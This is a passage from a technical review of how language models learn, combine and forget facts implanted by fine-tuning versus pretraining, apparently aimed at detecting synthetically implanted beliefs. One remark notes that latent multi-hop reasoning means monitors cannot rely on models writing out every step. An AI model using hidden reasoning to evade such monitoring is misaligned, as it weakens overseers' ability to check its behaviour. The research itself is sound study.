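Balesni and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why models fail to combine two implanted facts. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to build a hidden state that makes it output "Hay". Training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to look up Showing when it reads "Hay" in the text. To answer a two-hop question, the model must look up the birthplace using the hidden state from the marriage fact. If that state is a poor substitute for reading "Hay", the lookup fails. Writing out the steps fixes this because the model then reads the name.

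But in the Nadia example, fine-tuning taught the model to output "Scala" in the same way that it taught it to output "Hay", and the model could still sometimes get from Scala to Martin Odersky. Balesni and colleagues say this surprised them and do not explain it. The failure with Russ must therefore involve something other than the form in which fine-tuning stores the first fact. An obvious difference is that Scala appears in a great many facts in the pretraining text, while Hay appears in exactly two.

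Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, supply a likely part of the answer. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 facts about 2,000 abstract entities, along with 273,600 two-hop questions. They kept 2,000 of the facts out of all the two-hop questions. The model learned those facts too, but had never practised combining them with anything. The test had four parts:

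| Had the model practised combining the first fact? | Had it practised combining the second? | Two-hop result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | perfect after long training |
| no | yes | rises later in training |
| yes | no | near chance |
| no | no | near chance |

Success depended on whether the second fact had already served as the second step of some other question. This fits both earlier results. Pretraining text probably combines the fact that Odersky created Scala with many other facts, whereas no demonstration used Hay's birthplace as a second step.

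The reason is that the lower and upper layers do different jobs. When the model answers a direct question about Hay's birthplace, the lower layers find the answer, Showing, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. Zhang and colleagues found that for direct questions, a linear map could predict the final hidden state almost perfectly from the one at layer 5. The map fitted much less well for two-hop questions, where the lower layers have only identified Hay and the upper layers must still find the birthplace. But training on direct questions never stored the birthplace in the upper layers.

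They also compared the bridge entity's hidden state at layer 5 with its state at layer 1 when the text names it. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.003, so the model's output and input forms of the entity pointed in essentially unrelated directions.

Zhang and colleagues then made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that the model ran the same layers twice, a design called a looped transformer. The similarity rose to 0.81. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact lacked practice, and to 84% when both did. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, the corresponding scores were 79% and 66%.

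On this account, an ordinary transformer can use a fact in any step only after learning it twice, once in the lower layers for direct questions and once in the upper layers for second steps. Consistent with this, small models trained on synthetic facts need about twice as many parameters to learn to answer two-hop questions as to learn the single facts alone. A looped model can use one copy for both purposes.

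In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) ran the most direct test of the mismatch. They built small looped models that pass the bridge entity from the first run through the layers to the second. When the entity was passed as a token embedding, the form a word has when the model reads it, two of the three designs correctly answered almost every question about entities that had never served as a bridge in training. When it was passed as a hidden state instead, the models could not use it. Accuracy never settled above 3%, even though the state predicted the right bridge for at least 99.9% of the questions.

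This strongly supports the hypothesis, though only in a toy language with one sentence pattern. The success was also less stable when Zhang and Chen trained their best design to predict every token, as real language models do. Accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then fell to 49%, while the model continued to recall both facts.

Zhang and Chen's plain looped model, which had no special channel for the bridge, failed almost completely, while Zhang and colleagues found that looping was enough. The amount of practice may explain the difference. Zhang and Chen used two or four two-hop examples per fact in the practised set, and Zhang and colleagues used about seven.

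### How a pretrained model puts a new fact to use

Toy models show what can go wrong, but not how a large pretrained model succeeds with someone like Nadia. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, traced such a success in OLMo-7b, an open model with seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on facts like "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and asked which language the people in John Doe's city speak. In their account, three groups of components cooperate, where a component is a feed-forward block or an attention head at a particular layer and token:

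1. Informative components store the new link from John Doe to Tokyo as a change in their weights.
2. Upstream components read the question and turn it into a query that the stored link responds to. Fine-tuning does not change them in any way that matters.
3. Downstream components receive Tokyo and convert it to Japanese, which the model could already do.

Feng and colleagues call the three groups together "extractive structures". To find each group, they combined parts of the model from before and after fine-tuning. Let $R$ be a measure of how strongly the original model favours the right answer. A component $C$ is informative if giving it its new weights $W'_C$, and changing nothing else, raises $R$:

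$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C] - R$$

It is downstream if it helps with its old weights $W_C$, provided that it receives the input $z'_C$ that it would get in the fine-tuned model:

$$D_C = R[y_C \leftarrow f_C(z'_C, W_C)] - R$$

Here $f_C$ is the component's computation and $y_C$ is its output. A component is upstream if its output matters more once the later layers have their new weights.

The scores placed the new fact in the feed-forward blocks of the early and middle layers, at the tokens of John Doe's name. The conversion to Japanese happened in late layers, at the end of the question. Feng and colleagues also taught the model facts needed for the second step of the reasoning, such as "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", and asked for the mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji temple. For these questions, the useful copy of the new fact was in the late layers.

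Fine-tuning can't anticipate which kind of question will follow, and it seems to write the fact in both places. To check this, the researchers froze some of the layers during fine-tuning. The scores below are the average rank of the right answer among the options, where 0 means that the model always put it first:

| Layers frozen | New fact comes first | New fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0 | 1.8 |
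| first 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| all | 9.3 | 9.5 |

Direct recall of the new facts was perfect unless all the layers were frozen. Two models could therefore recall an implanted fact equally well but differ completely in their ability to combine it with another fact.

The last column conflicts with the rule from the toy models. The model had never been trained on an inference with "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" as its second step, yet it could use the fact that way. The test only required ranking the right answer near the top, which is easier than giving it, and Feng and colleagues report that the effect appears only at certain learning rates. Still, the rule is probably too strict for large pretrained models. Their late layers have processed Tokyo, unlike Hay, in a vast number of contexts, which may make it easier to attach another fact to Tokyo there.

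### Why the order of the data matters

Feng and colleagues also propose how pretraining creates extractive structures. Suppose a model's weights already store the fact that John Doe lives in Tokyo when it is trained on a sentence saying that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. The model can memorise the new sentence or learn to derive it from the stored fact. If it is trained on the sentence about the language first, it can only memorise it, because it has no stored fact to derive it from. They therefore predict that a model will learn to use stored facts only when those facts come before their implications in training.

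To test this, they invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", and assigned an animal to each city. If Tokyo's animal is the tiger, "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained models on such facts and implications in different orders, then taught them dax facts about new people and tested the wug implications. Models that had seen the facts first, or both kinds of sentence mixed together, did much better than models that had seen the implications first, although all of them had learned the training sentences. The implications-first models did improve slightly, which the theory doesn't explain.

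A further experiment looked for the extractive structures in the weights. The researchers took the weight change from teaching a model the implications, after it had learned the facts, and added it to a second model that had learned the same names paired with different cities. The average rank of the right animal for the new pairings improved from 9.1 to 1.1. When the weight change came from a model that had learned the implications without the facts, the rank only reached 8.4. The first weight change must have carried a procedure for getting from a city to its animal, along with some memorised answers. Both effects also appeared in versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

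The best argument that timing itself matters is that a model may see trillions of tokens of text after learning a fact early in pretraining, and each time the fact's implications turn up, it has a chance to learn how to use the fact. It has no such chances with a fact it learns in the last hour of fine-tuning. But the same experiments show that the model can apply procedures it learned from other facts to a late fact, so the disadvantage is only partial.

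### Failures within pretraining

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that models can also fail to combine facts they learned in pretraining, so the failure is not peculiar to late learning. They pretrained small GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. They wrote each biography in five wordings, with the attributes shuffled. One group of people appeared only in these biographies. For the other group, some versions of the training text also included combined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend.

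When the text contained no combined facts, the models correctly answered 97% of direct questions and 1% of two-hop questions about the first group. The two-hop score was 1% for models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters. Adding two-hop questions to the later fine-tuning did not improve accuracy on two-hop questions about this group either.

With the most effective mix of combined facts, two-hop accuracy rose to 76% for the exposed group but stayed at 1% for the unexposed group. That model recalled fewer single facts about the unexposed people, 82% instead of 97%, but this drop is far too small to explain the result.

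Two-hop accuracy also depended on the kind of training text. It was 2% when models trained only on sentences that named the friend as well as the birthday, 54% when the sentences left out the friend's name, and 71% when the same facts were written as database triples. As with reversed recall, the models learned to do what the training text made them practise. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method of combining facts. If so, some of the 76% may be closer to memory than to reasoning. Three-hop accuracy stayed between 1% and 2% throughout.

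In this design, an unexposed person's friends and enemies are unexposed too, so the results can't show whether the practice is necessary for the first fact, the second or both. They do show that a fact can appear in pretraining data from the start, in varied wording, and still be useless for latent reasoning.

Their models were tiny, and larger ones might learn the skill from ordinary text. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu pretrained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens of filtered web text. In the test, each prompt contained three statements like "Ann was born in 1987" and three like "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", followed by a request for Bob's year of birth. All the models scored at least 99% when the prompt stated the year directly. When they had to combine two statements, the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached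 about 50%, and every other model stayed within five points of the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years. The 8-billion-parameter models' advantage mostly disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

The facts in this test are in the prompt, so it measures the ability to combine facts, not how a model stores them. It is still relevant because a model that can't combine two facts in its prompt is unlikely to combine two in its weights. The ability seems to need a lot of training, and was only beginning to appear at a trillion tokens.

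### Scores on natural facts

Much larger models can do it. One set of two-hop questions uses only natural facts, in combinations that are unlikely to appear in any text, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The models had to answer immediately:

| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
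| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Newer models have not always done better, since Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. Gemini 3 Pro dates from late 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 may well score higher.

The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts that end with a count from 1 to 300 as filler. The count contains no reasoning steps, but it gives the model more tokens to process before it answers. Without it, Gemini scored 46% on two-hop questions and Opus 4 scored 17%. Gemini's written reasoning also can't be switched off completely, so some hidden reasoning may have raised its score, even though the test counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong.

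Opus 4 did better on a selection of better-known facts, reaching 52%, but Gemini did slightly worse on them. These scores also suggest that a monitor can't rely on models having to write down every step.

### How strong the evidence is

The results differ most according to where each of the two facts came from:

| First fact | Second fact | Latent two-hop result |
|---|---|---|
| implanted | implanted, in a separate document | chance (Balesni and colleagues) |
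| implanted | natural | about 20% (Balesni and colleagues) |
| natural | implanted | right answer ranked near the top (Feng and colleagues) |
| pretrained, never combined | pretrained, never combined | about 1% (Karmim and colleagues) |
| natural | natural | 9.7% for GPT-4, 60% for Gemini 3 Pro |

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that two facts both came from fine-tuning on separate documents, and then sees the model fail to combine them. Models nearly always fail to combine facts learned that way. If the alternative is a pair of natural facts in a model like GPT-4, which fails on about 90% of such pairs, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.90, or about 1.1, and the probability of fine-tuning rises to 53%. In a model like Gemini 3 Pro, which fails on 40%, the ratio is 2.5 and the probability rises to 71%. If the alternative is a pair of pretrained facts that no text ever combined,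 the ratio is about 1, so the failure does not help distinguish the two explanations.

These figures come from different models and different questions, and the Gemini figure depends on the assumption that a model that strong would fail to combine implanted facts. GPT-4o was the strongest model in which Balesni and colleagues implanted facts. If the assumption holds, the test becomes more useful as models get better at combining facts they learned in pretraining.

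Some facts from pretraining will probably look as isolated as implanted ones. Mehri and Schütze call a fact "inert" if a model can recall it but not build on it in a given task, although their task did not involve two-hop questions.

A success on this test is more informative than a failure. None of the fine-tuned models could combine two implanted facts from separate documents, so a model that combines two facts without written steps probably learned at least one of them another way, perhaps in pretraining or from a document that contained both. The second possibility limits the test's usefulness for synthetic document fine-tuning. Tens of thousands of documents describing the same invented world will tend to mention its facts together, and a model trained on them may pass for that reason alone.

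## Slow learning of unfamiliar facts

The third candidate signature is learning speed: during fine-tuning, a model needs many more passes over the data to fit facts it didn't know than facts it did. The claim comes from Gekhman and colleagues, who fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on questions about real people, places and works. They were studying whether new facts make a model hallucinate, and they found this difference when they checked which training examples the model had fitted at each stage.

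### Four degrees of knowing

They first had to establish what the model already knew. They put each question to it with ten different prompts, each of which began with four solved questions of the same kind. For each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers sampled at random from its probabilities. The 170 answers per question placed each fact in one of four categories:

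| Category | Rule | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | top answer right with all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | top answer right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | top answer never right, but at least one sample right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
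| Unknown | no answer right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The boundaries are blurred at the lower end. A model that samples 160 occupations for Scott McGrew may produce "journalist" by luck. Conversely, a model that gives the right answer one time in a thousand would miss it in all 160 samples about 85% of the time. The scoring also required an exact match, and when the researchers checked 100 answers marked wrong, ten were paraphrases or differed in level of detail. Still, the Unknown category held up well, since no model answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly after fine-tuning on other facts.

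### Training sets with more and fewer unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of 6,142 questions each, varying the share of Unknown facts but keeping the mix of relations, such as birthplace and spouse, the same. They trained on each set for 50 passes, by which time the model had fitted every example. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after five to ten passes, when the model had fitted most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones, whatever the mixture.

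The earlier study tested only one model, but Kaplan and colleagues later saw the same order in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Those models were almost perfect on the known examples within one or two passes through the training data, before they had learned many of the unknown ones.

The delay affects accuracy on other facts. At the best stopping point, removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference, because the model had barely learned them. After 50 passes, the models trained with unknown examples did worse than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the unknown share. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship with a linear model, fitted to the results after every pass on every training set:

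$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{kn}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{unk}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{kn}$ and $N_{unk}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has fitted. For a training set that is half known and half unknown, the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5, or about 40.6%, when the model has fitted only the known half. It falls by 8.3 × 0.5 points, to about 36.4%, when the model has also fitted the unknown half.

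Measured accuracy on the half-and-half set was 43.0% at the best stopping point and 38.8% at the end. The formula's predictions are more than two points too low at both stages, but it predicts the size of the drop almost exactly. It is less accurate at the extremes. For a training set made up entirely of Unknown facts, it predicts 28.6% at the end, but measured accuracy was 25.8%. All these scores look low because about a third of the test questions were also Unknown.

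Long training alone does not explain the drop, since accuracy barely fell over 50 passes when the training set contained only known facts. With only unknown facts, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end. Training on unknown facts also reduced accuracy on seven relations absent from the training data, though the effect was smaller, with coefficients of 3.2 and −3.0. When the researchers replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know", the model declined many test questions, but its accuracy on those it answered stayed at 61.8% throughout training.

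### Eliciting a fact and storing one

Gekhman and colleagues take the slow fitting as support for the view that models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, while fine-tuning teaches them to use it. The difference in speed is weak evidence for this view, though the view may be right. PaLM already named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind before fine-tuning, so training on that question could only teach it to state the fact in the required form. The location of Benedict was missing from the model, so fine-tuning had to add it. Storing the fact about Holmes also took training, but the comparison leaves that training out because it happened during pretraining, over an unknown number of documents. A fair test of late learning would compare how long the model takes to store similar facts early and late in training.

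Two results support treating eliciting and storing as different processes. In the first, Kaplan and colleagues updated only some of the weights of a small Qwen model:

| Weights updated | Known examples fitted | Unknown examples fitted |
|---|---|---|
| attention blocks only | 94.6% | 1.0% |
| feed-forward blocks only | 99.7% | 94.1% |
| all | 99.0% | 94.6% |

Changing the attention blocks was enough to elicit facts but not to store them. This may be partly because attention blocks contain fewer weights than feed-forward blocks, but the gap between 94.6% and 1.0% is too wide for the two kinds of example to need the same change.

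In the original study, models fine-tuned only on MaybeKnown facts correctly answered 69.9% of the MaybeKnown test questions, compared with 60.1% for models fine-tuned only on HighlyKnown facts. No test fact appeared in either training set, so the extra 9.8 points must have come from getting better at stating facts the models had already learned in pretraining.

Facts also fall between the two extremes, as *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* shows. Its researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B the identifiers of 800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of medical abnormalities in which ataxia, for instance, is HP:0001251. Before training, the model gave the right identifier for 2.8% of the terms. The researchers also drew 50 random answers per term and counted the model as having latent knowledge if at least one was right. They then trained it for 20 passes, with five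 wordings of each question:

| | Latent knowledge | No latent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a term | 2.9 passes | 11.4 passes |
| Learned by the end | 98.4% | 69.7% |
| Fastest rate of learning | 21.1% of terms per pass | 9.7% of terms per pass |

The model also learned terms with a stronger trace faster. Terms it got right in at least 10% of the random answers took 1.0 passes on average, and those with a weaker trace took 3.4. After the researchers adjusted for how often the terms and identifiers appear in the medical literature, a term the model had latent knowledge of was still about 2.6 times as likely to be learned at any given pass as one without (the results table gives 2.72). The percentages imply that the model had latent knowledge of only about 60 of the 800 terms, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large.

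The same researchers trained the model on half of a set of terms from the Gene Ontology, a similar catalogue for genes, and tested it on the other half. After training, the model gave the right identifier for 22 of the 379 untrained terms it had previously got wrong, mostly terms for which it had latent knowledge. Identifiers are close to arbitrary, so the model could hardly have worked these out from the terms it was trained on. Training on some terms probably elicited what the model already knew about a few others.

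Someone watching a training run can therefore identify the facts that were new to the model by how slowly it learns them, but asking the model the same questions before training would be more direct.

### Slow learning from scratch

Models also store facts slowly when they have no earlier training. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of invented people, 64,000 in the standard set-up. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The training text never repeated a biography exactly, and the tests used sentence patterns the model had not seen with that person, so memorised sentences could not raise the score.

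The model learned in three phases. It first quickly learned which birthplaces and employers are common overall. Its performance then plateaued at the level of an ideal guesser who knows these frequencies but nothing about any individual. It started to learn who was born where only after this plateau. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which Zucchet and colleagues varied from 4,000 to 256,000.

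During the plateau, the model develops the attention patterns it needs to recall facts. Until attention links the birthplace to the person's name, the training error spreads over irrelevant words, and the weights that should store the fact receive little useful correction. Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by training a model from scratch with the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared. Patterns copied from very early in training made learning slower than untrained patterns did, because at that stage the model attends to the kind of attribute and neglects the name.

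The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared more often than others in the training data, because the model could develop its recall mechanism on the frequent names and then use it for the rest. In one comparison with 128,000 people, a model first trained on a subset of them ended at 94.9% accuracy.

A pretrained model already has this machinery, and in these experiments new groups of people became easier to learn as training went on, at least until the learning rate became very small. This should make late learning faster. But a model that has learned many facts also makes confident wrong guesses about people who weren't in its training data, and Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning first has to undo these guesses. A new model does not have this problem. Late learning could therefore be faster or slower than early learning, so slowness alone doesn't show when a model learned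 a fact.

### How slow learning could leave a weaker memory

Once a model has fully learned a fact, the number of passes it took is history. Speed could still mark the stored fact if slow learning leaves a weaker memory, and one way to measure strength is the margin:

$$m = s_{\text{right}} - \max s_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $s$ is the score that the model gives an answer before it converts scores to probabilities. Two facts can both score 100% on a test while one has a wide margin over the next-best answer and the other barely wins. In a simplified theory of memory, Kaplan and colleagues derive how the margin affects the chance that later training will make the model forget a fact:

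$$P(\text{forget}) \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right)$$

The function $g$ falls as its argument rises, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $d$ is the size of the hidden state, and $S$ is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old fact's subject and each new fact's subject. Halving the margin therefore does as much harm as doubling the learning rate or quadrupling $S$. The theory is meant to predict which facts will be forgotten more often, not exact rates, and the experiments tested the overlap between subjects rather than the margin.

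Slowly learned facts probably end up with smaller margins in many training runs because they have less training left after the model first gets them right. In a run of 20 passes, a fact that the model first gets right on the second pass has 18 more passes to widen its margin, while one that it first gets right on the nineteenth has only one. If so, these facts are weak because training stopped soon after the model learned them, and further passes should strengthen them.

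Direct evidence is mixed on whether models forget slowly learned material more easily. Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, found that image classifiers rarely forgot examples they had learned early and were more likely to forget those they had learned later. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) reports the same pattern for language models, but the correlation was modest and concerned examples from various tasks rather than isolated facts. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) found that the concepts a model learned most strongly were also the ones it later forgot most, which seems to point the other way. But that study measured how much the model learned rather than how quickly, and larger gains leave more room for later losses.

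The medical study gives little support to the idea that stronger latent knowledge protects a fact during fine-tuning. Of 43 Gene Ontology terms that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, it got 24 wrong at some point during it. The strength of latent knowledge did not predict which ones, but with so few terms, the estimate is compatible with either a large protective effect or a large harmful one. Including a term in the training data cut the risk of such an error by about 90%.

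### Forgetting of late facts

Facts learned in fine-tuning can be fragile. Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, trained models on 2,000 unfamiliar facts until they scored 100%, then trained them on something else. After training on a second set of facts, average accuracy on the first set fell to 47.0% and 39.8% for two collections of trivia questions, and to 13.5% for pairs of random strings. Accuracy fell less on average after training on code, mathematics or chat data, to 58.4% and 57.9% for the trivia questions and 38.9% for the random strings.

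These figures have no counterpart for pretrained facts with the same exposure, and other results suggest that the surrounding training matters a great deal. When Chen and colleagues mixed random words into the first stage and ordinary text into the second, accuracy on the random strings, measured after training on the second set of facts, rose from 13.5% to 53.2%, even though the strings were just as unfamiliar and came just as late in training.

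O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, separated the training of a fact from the training that follows it. They taught a Qwen3 model one invented fact, either as a repeated statement or through varied examples, and then ten more facts in one of the same two ways. These are the shares of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly:

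| First fact taught by | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Retention of a fact changed by almost 38 points depending on how the model learned later facts, but did not clearly depend on how it learned the fact itself. A model that can no longer answer questions about a fact may still retain part of it. O'Neill and colleagues taught the model a sequence of twenty facts by repetition, then looked at those for which it failed every question. Statements of those facts still kept a median of 69% of their gain in log-probability from training.

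A few studies compare fine-tuned facts with pretrained ones directly, but they do so by deliberately removing knowledge. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) found that Llama 2 lost knowledge of invented people more easily than knowledge of celebrities. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones in two models that process both images and text. Knowledge of the invented ones collapsed within the first pass of the removal training, while knowledge of the real ones declined much more slowly.

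Both results are consistent with a signature of late learning, but neither comparison controls for how much exposure the model had to the facts. The first study used the same number of questions for each person, but this does not offset the thousands of pages about a celebrity that the model may have seen in pretraining. Chew and colleagues also argue that a fine-tuned fact can be removed without losing any other knowledge, by restoring the original weights. This is true, but it would be equally true of a fact that fine-tuning had stored very firmly. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) suggests that changes made by fine-tuning may be superficial and easy to reverse, based on a single dataset of random birthdays.

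The best evidence that when a model learns something affects how well it retains it comes from *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers pretrained small models on web text, adding text about music for some of them. They then trained each model on the music text until it stopped improving, and finally on chemistry. The models predicted music text about equally well just before the chemistry stage, but those that had seen it in pretraining forgot less of it during that stage.

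Those models had also trained on more music text in total, so the researchers ran a second version in which every model trained on it exactly once. Moving part of that text into pretraining made the models worse at music immediately after the music stage, but better after later training on chemistry. Models that perform equally well now can therefore differ in how long they retain the knowledge. However, the early text was scattered among web pages while the late text came in one block, so timing was not the only difference. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted text across a whole subject, not whether they recalled particular facts.

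If the result carries over to single facts, an investigator could test a finished model without training records by fine-tuning a copy on unrelated material and recording which facts fail first. Rare facts and facts with small margins might also fail early, so to show that the early failures were facts learned late, the investigator would need to compare them with pretrained facts that have the same exposure and margin. None of these studies includes that comparison.

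## Errors about old facts after learning new ones

When a model learns new facts in fine-tuning, it often starts to get old ones wrong. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, a word that usually covers any false answer a model makes up and presents as fact, such as a biography of someone it has never read about. Kaplan and colleagues use the word only for a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. The biography doesn't count because the model never had the right answer. The distinction matters because a proposed cause may explain only one of these kinds of error.

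### How much the models forget

Kaplan and colleagues used questions about four relations, including which country a place is in. They asked Qwen 2.5 1.5B each question with 20 prompts and kept only the facts it always got right and those it never got right. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on known facts they had left out of the training data.

The fall in accuracy described earlier, about 15 points from a peak of 93%, began after the first two passes, once the model had learned the question format. Accuracy levelled off when the model had learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained no unknown facts, accuracy stayed steady and ended at about 96%. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B lost slightly less, ending 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts.

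Accuracy fell more on facts that the models had answered less reliably. It dropped from about 64% to 43% on facts that the small model had answered correctly with only some of the prompts. The pattern reversed for facts that the small model had never given as its top answer. Training on known facts alone cut accuracy on these from about 16% to 5%, while training on a mix of known and unknown facts left it at about 14%.

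The loss also appeared with ordinary training data. The researchers fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers in which facts are only incidental. Accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 86.9% and ended at 79.5%. The test had only 229 questions, so the drop was about 17 answers.

Fine-tuning can make a model forget old facts before it has learned much about the new ones. Zucchet and colleagues observed this in small models trained on invented biographies. When they fine-tuned the models on new people, performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped the models recover but did not prevent the initial collapse.

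### Habit, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations:

1. **Answering habit.** Fine-tuning rewards the model for answering every question, including those it knows nothing about, so it learns to answer regardless. Any set of unknown facts should then do similar damage, whatever the new entities are called.
2. **Limited capacity.** New facts take up room that old ones occupied. The losses should then spread across all the old facts and grow with the number of new ones.
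3. **Interference.** Similar entities have similar hidden states, so a weight change that stores a fact about one also alters the answers about others. The losses should then concentrate among old entities that resemble the new ones.

To separate these, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names built from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question wording was the same in both conditions, and the model learned all the new facts in both, so neither the wording nor how many facts it learned could explain a difference in forgetting.

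Learning a million facts about name-like places lowered the model's accuracy on old facts by 39 points. Learning facts about random identifiers lowered it by between 0 and 4 points, at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. Replacing the real countries in the answers with made-up ones or random labels made little difference. The loss stayed between 38 and 41 points for name-like places and at about 4 points for random identifiers.

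They also built two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of a name-like place with pieces of random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the hidden states for each kind of name were to those for real cities. They also trained a probe to recognise cities. They then taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind:

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Probability of "city" from the probe | Accuracy lost on old facts |
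|---|---|---|---|
| random identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 points |
| name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 points |
| name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 points |
| name-like | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A capacity limit can't explain this, because the number of new facts is the same in every row. Capacity could still matter in a model that is closer to full, since these experiments probably did not come near the limit. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes fewer than eight bits, so a million answers take fewer than eight million bits, and the model has 1.5 billion weights.

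The results also rule out a habit of answering that ignores what the question is about, but the model could still have a habit that it applies only to names that look like places.

### Drift in the hidden states of old entities

If new facts interfere with old ones, the hidden states of the old entities may change too. Kaplan and colleagues recorded the middle-layer hidden state at the last token of each held-out place name. They defined drift as one minus the cosine similarity between this state before fine-tuning and at a given point during it.

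Drift rose to about 5% in the first pass, as the model learned the question format, whether the new places had random identifiers or name-like ones. It then stayed at about 5% with random identifiers but rose to about 11% with name-like ones, the condition with the most forgetting.

The average similarity between the hidden states of old and new places fell by about 0.09, and the similarities among the old places also changed. The researchers suggest that the model forms separate clusters for the new places and displaces the old places near them. This evidence is correlational because they did not test whether moving the hidden states back restored the right answers.

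### Why overlap should cause forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues explain the effect of names by treating the model's store of facts as an associative memory, a single matrix that links subjects to answers. Each subject $x$ has a key $k_x$, which is its hidden state, and each answer $y$ has an output direction $u_y$. The matrix $W$ adds up one product per stored fact:

$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, k_x^{\top}, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

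Here $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$, and $s_y(x)$ is the score of answer $y$ when the question is about $x$. The model gives the answer with the highest score.

Suppose the model now trains on a new fact with subject $j$ and answer $a$. The loss is $-\log p_a$, where $p_y$ is the model's current probability for answer $y$. Its gradient with respect to the score of $y$ is $p_y - 1$ for the right answer and $p_y$ for every other answer. Since each score is $u_y^{\top} W k_j$, the gradient with respect to $W$ is the sum of these terms times $u_y k_j^{\top}$. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the matrix by:

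$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_a - \bar{u})\,k_j^{\top}, \qquad \bar{u} = \sum_y p_y u_y$$

The same change affects the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$:

$$u_y^{\top}\,\Delta W\,k_h = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

The first inner product determines which answers' scores rise and which fall. The second, the overlap between the two subjects' keys, determines how much of that change reaches the old subject. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of Greece also rises for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between the keys for Bergadena and Milan.

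Many new facts shift the scores in different directions, so the shifts partly cancel. Their combined size is roughly proportional to $\eta\sqrt{S/d}$, where $S$ is the sum of the squared overlaps, which is why this term appears in the earlier formula for forgetting. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy when the combined shift towards another country exceeds Italy's margin.

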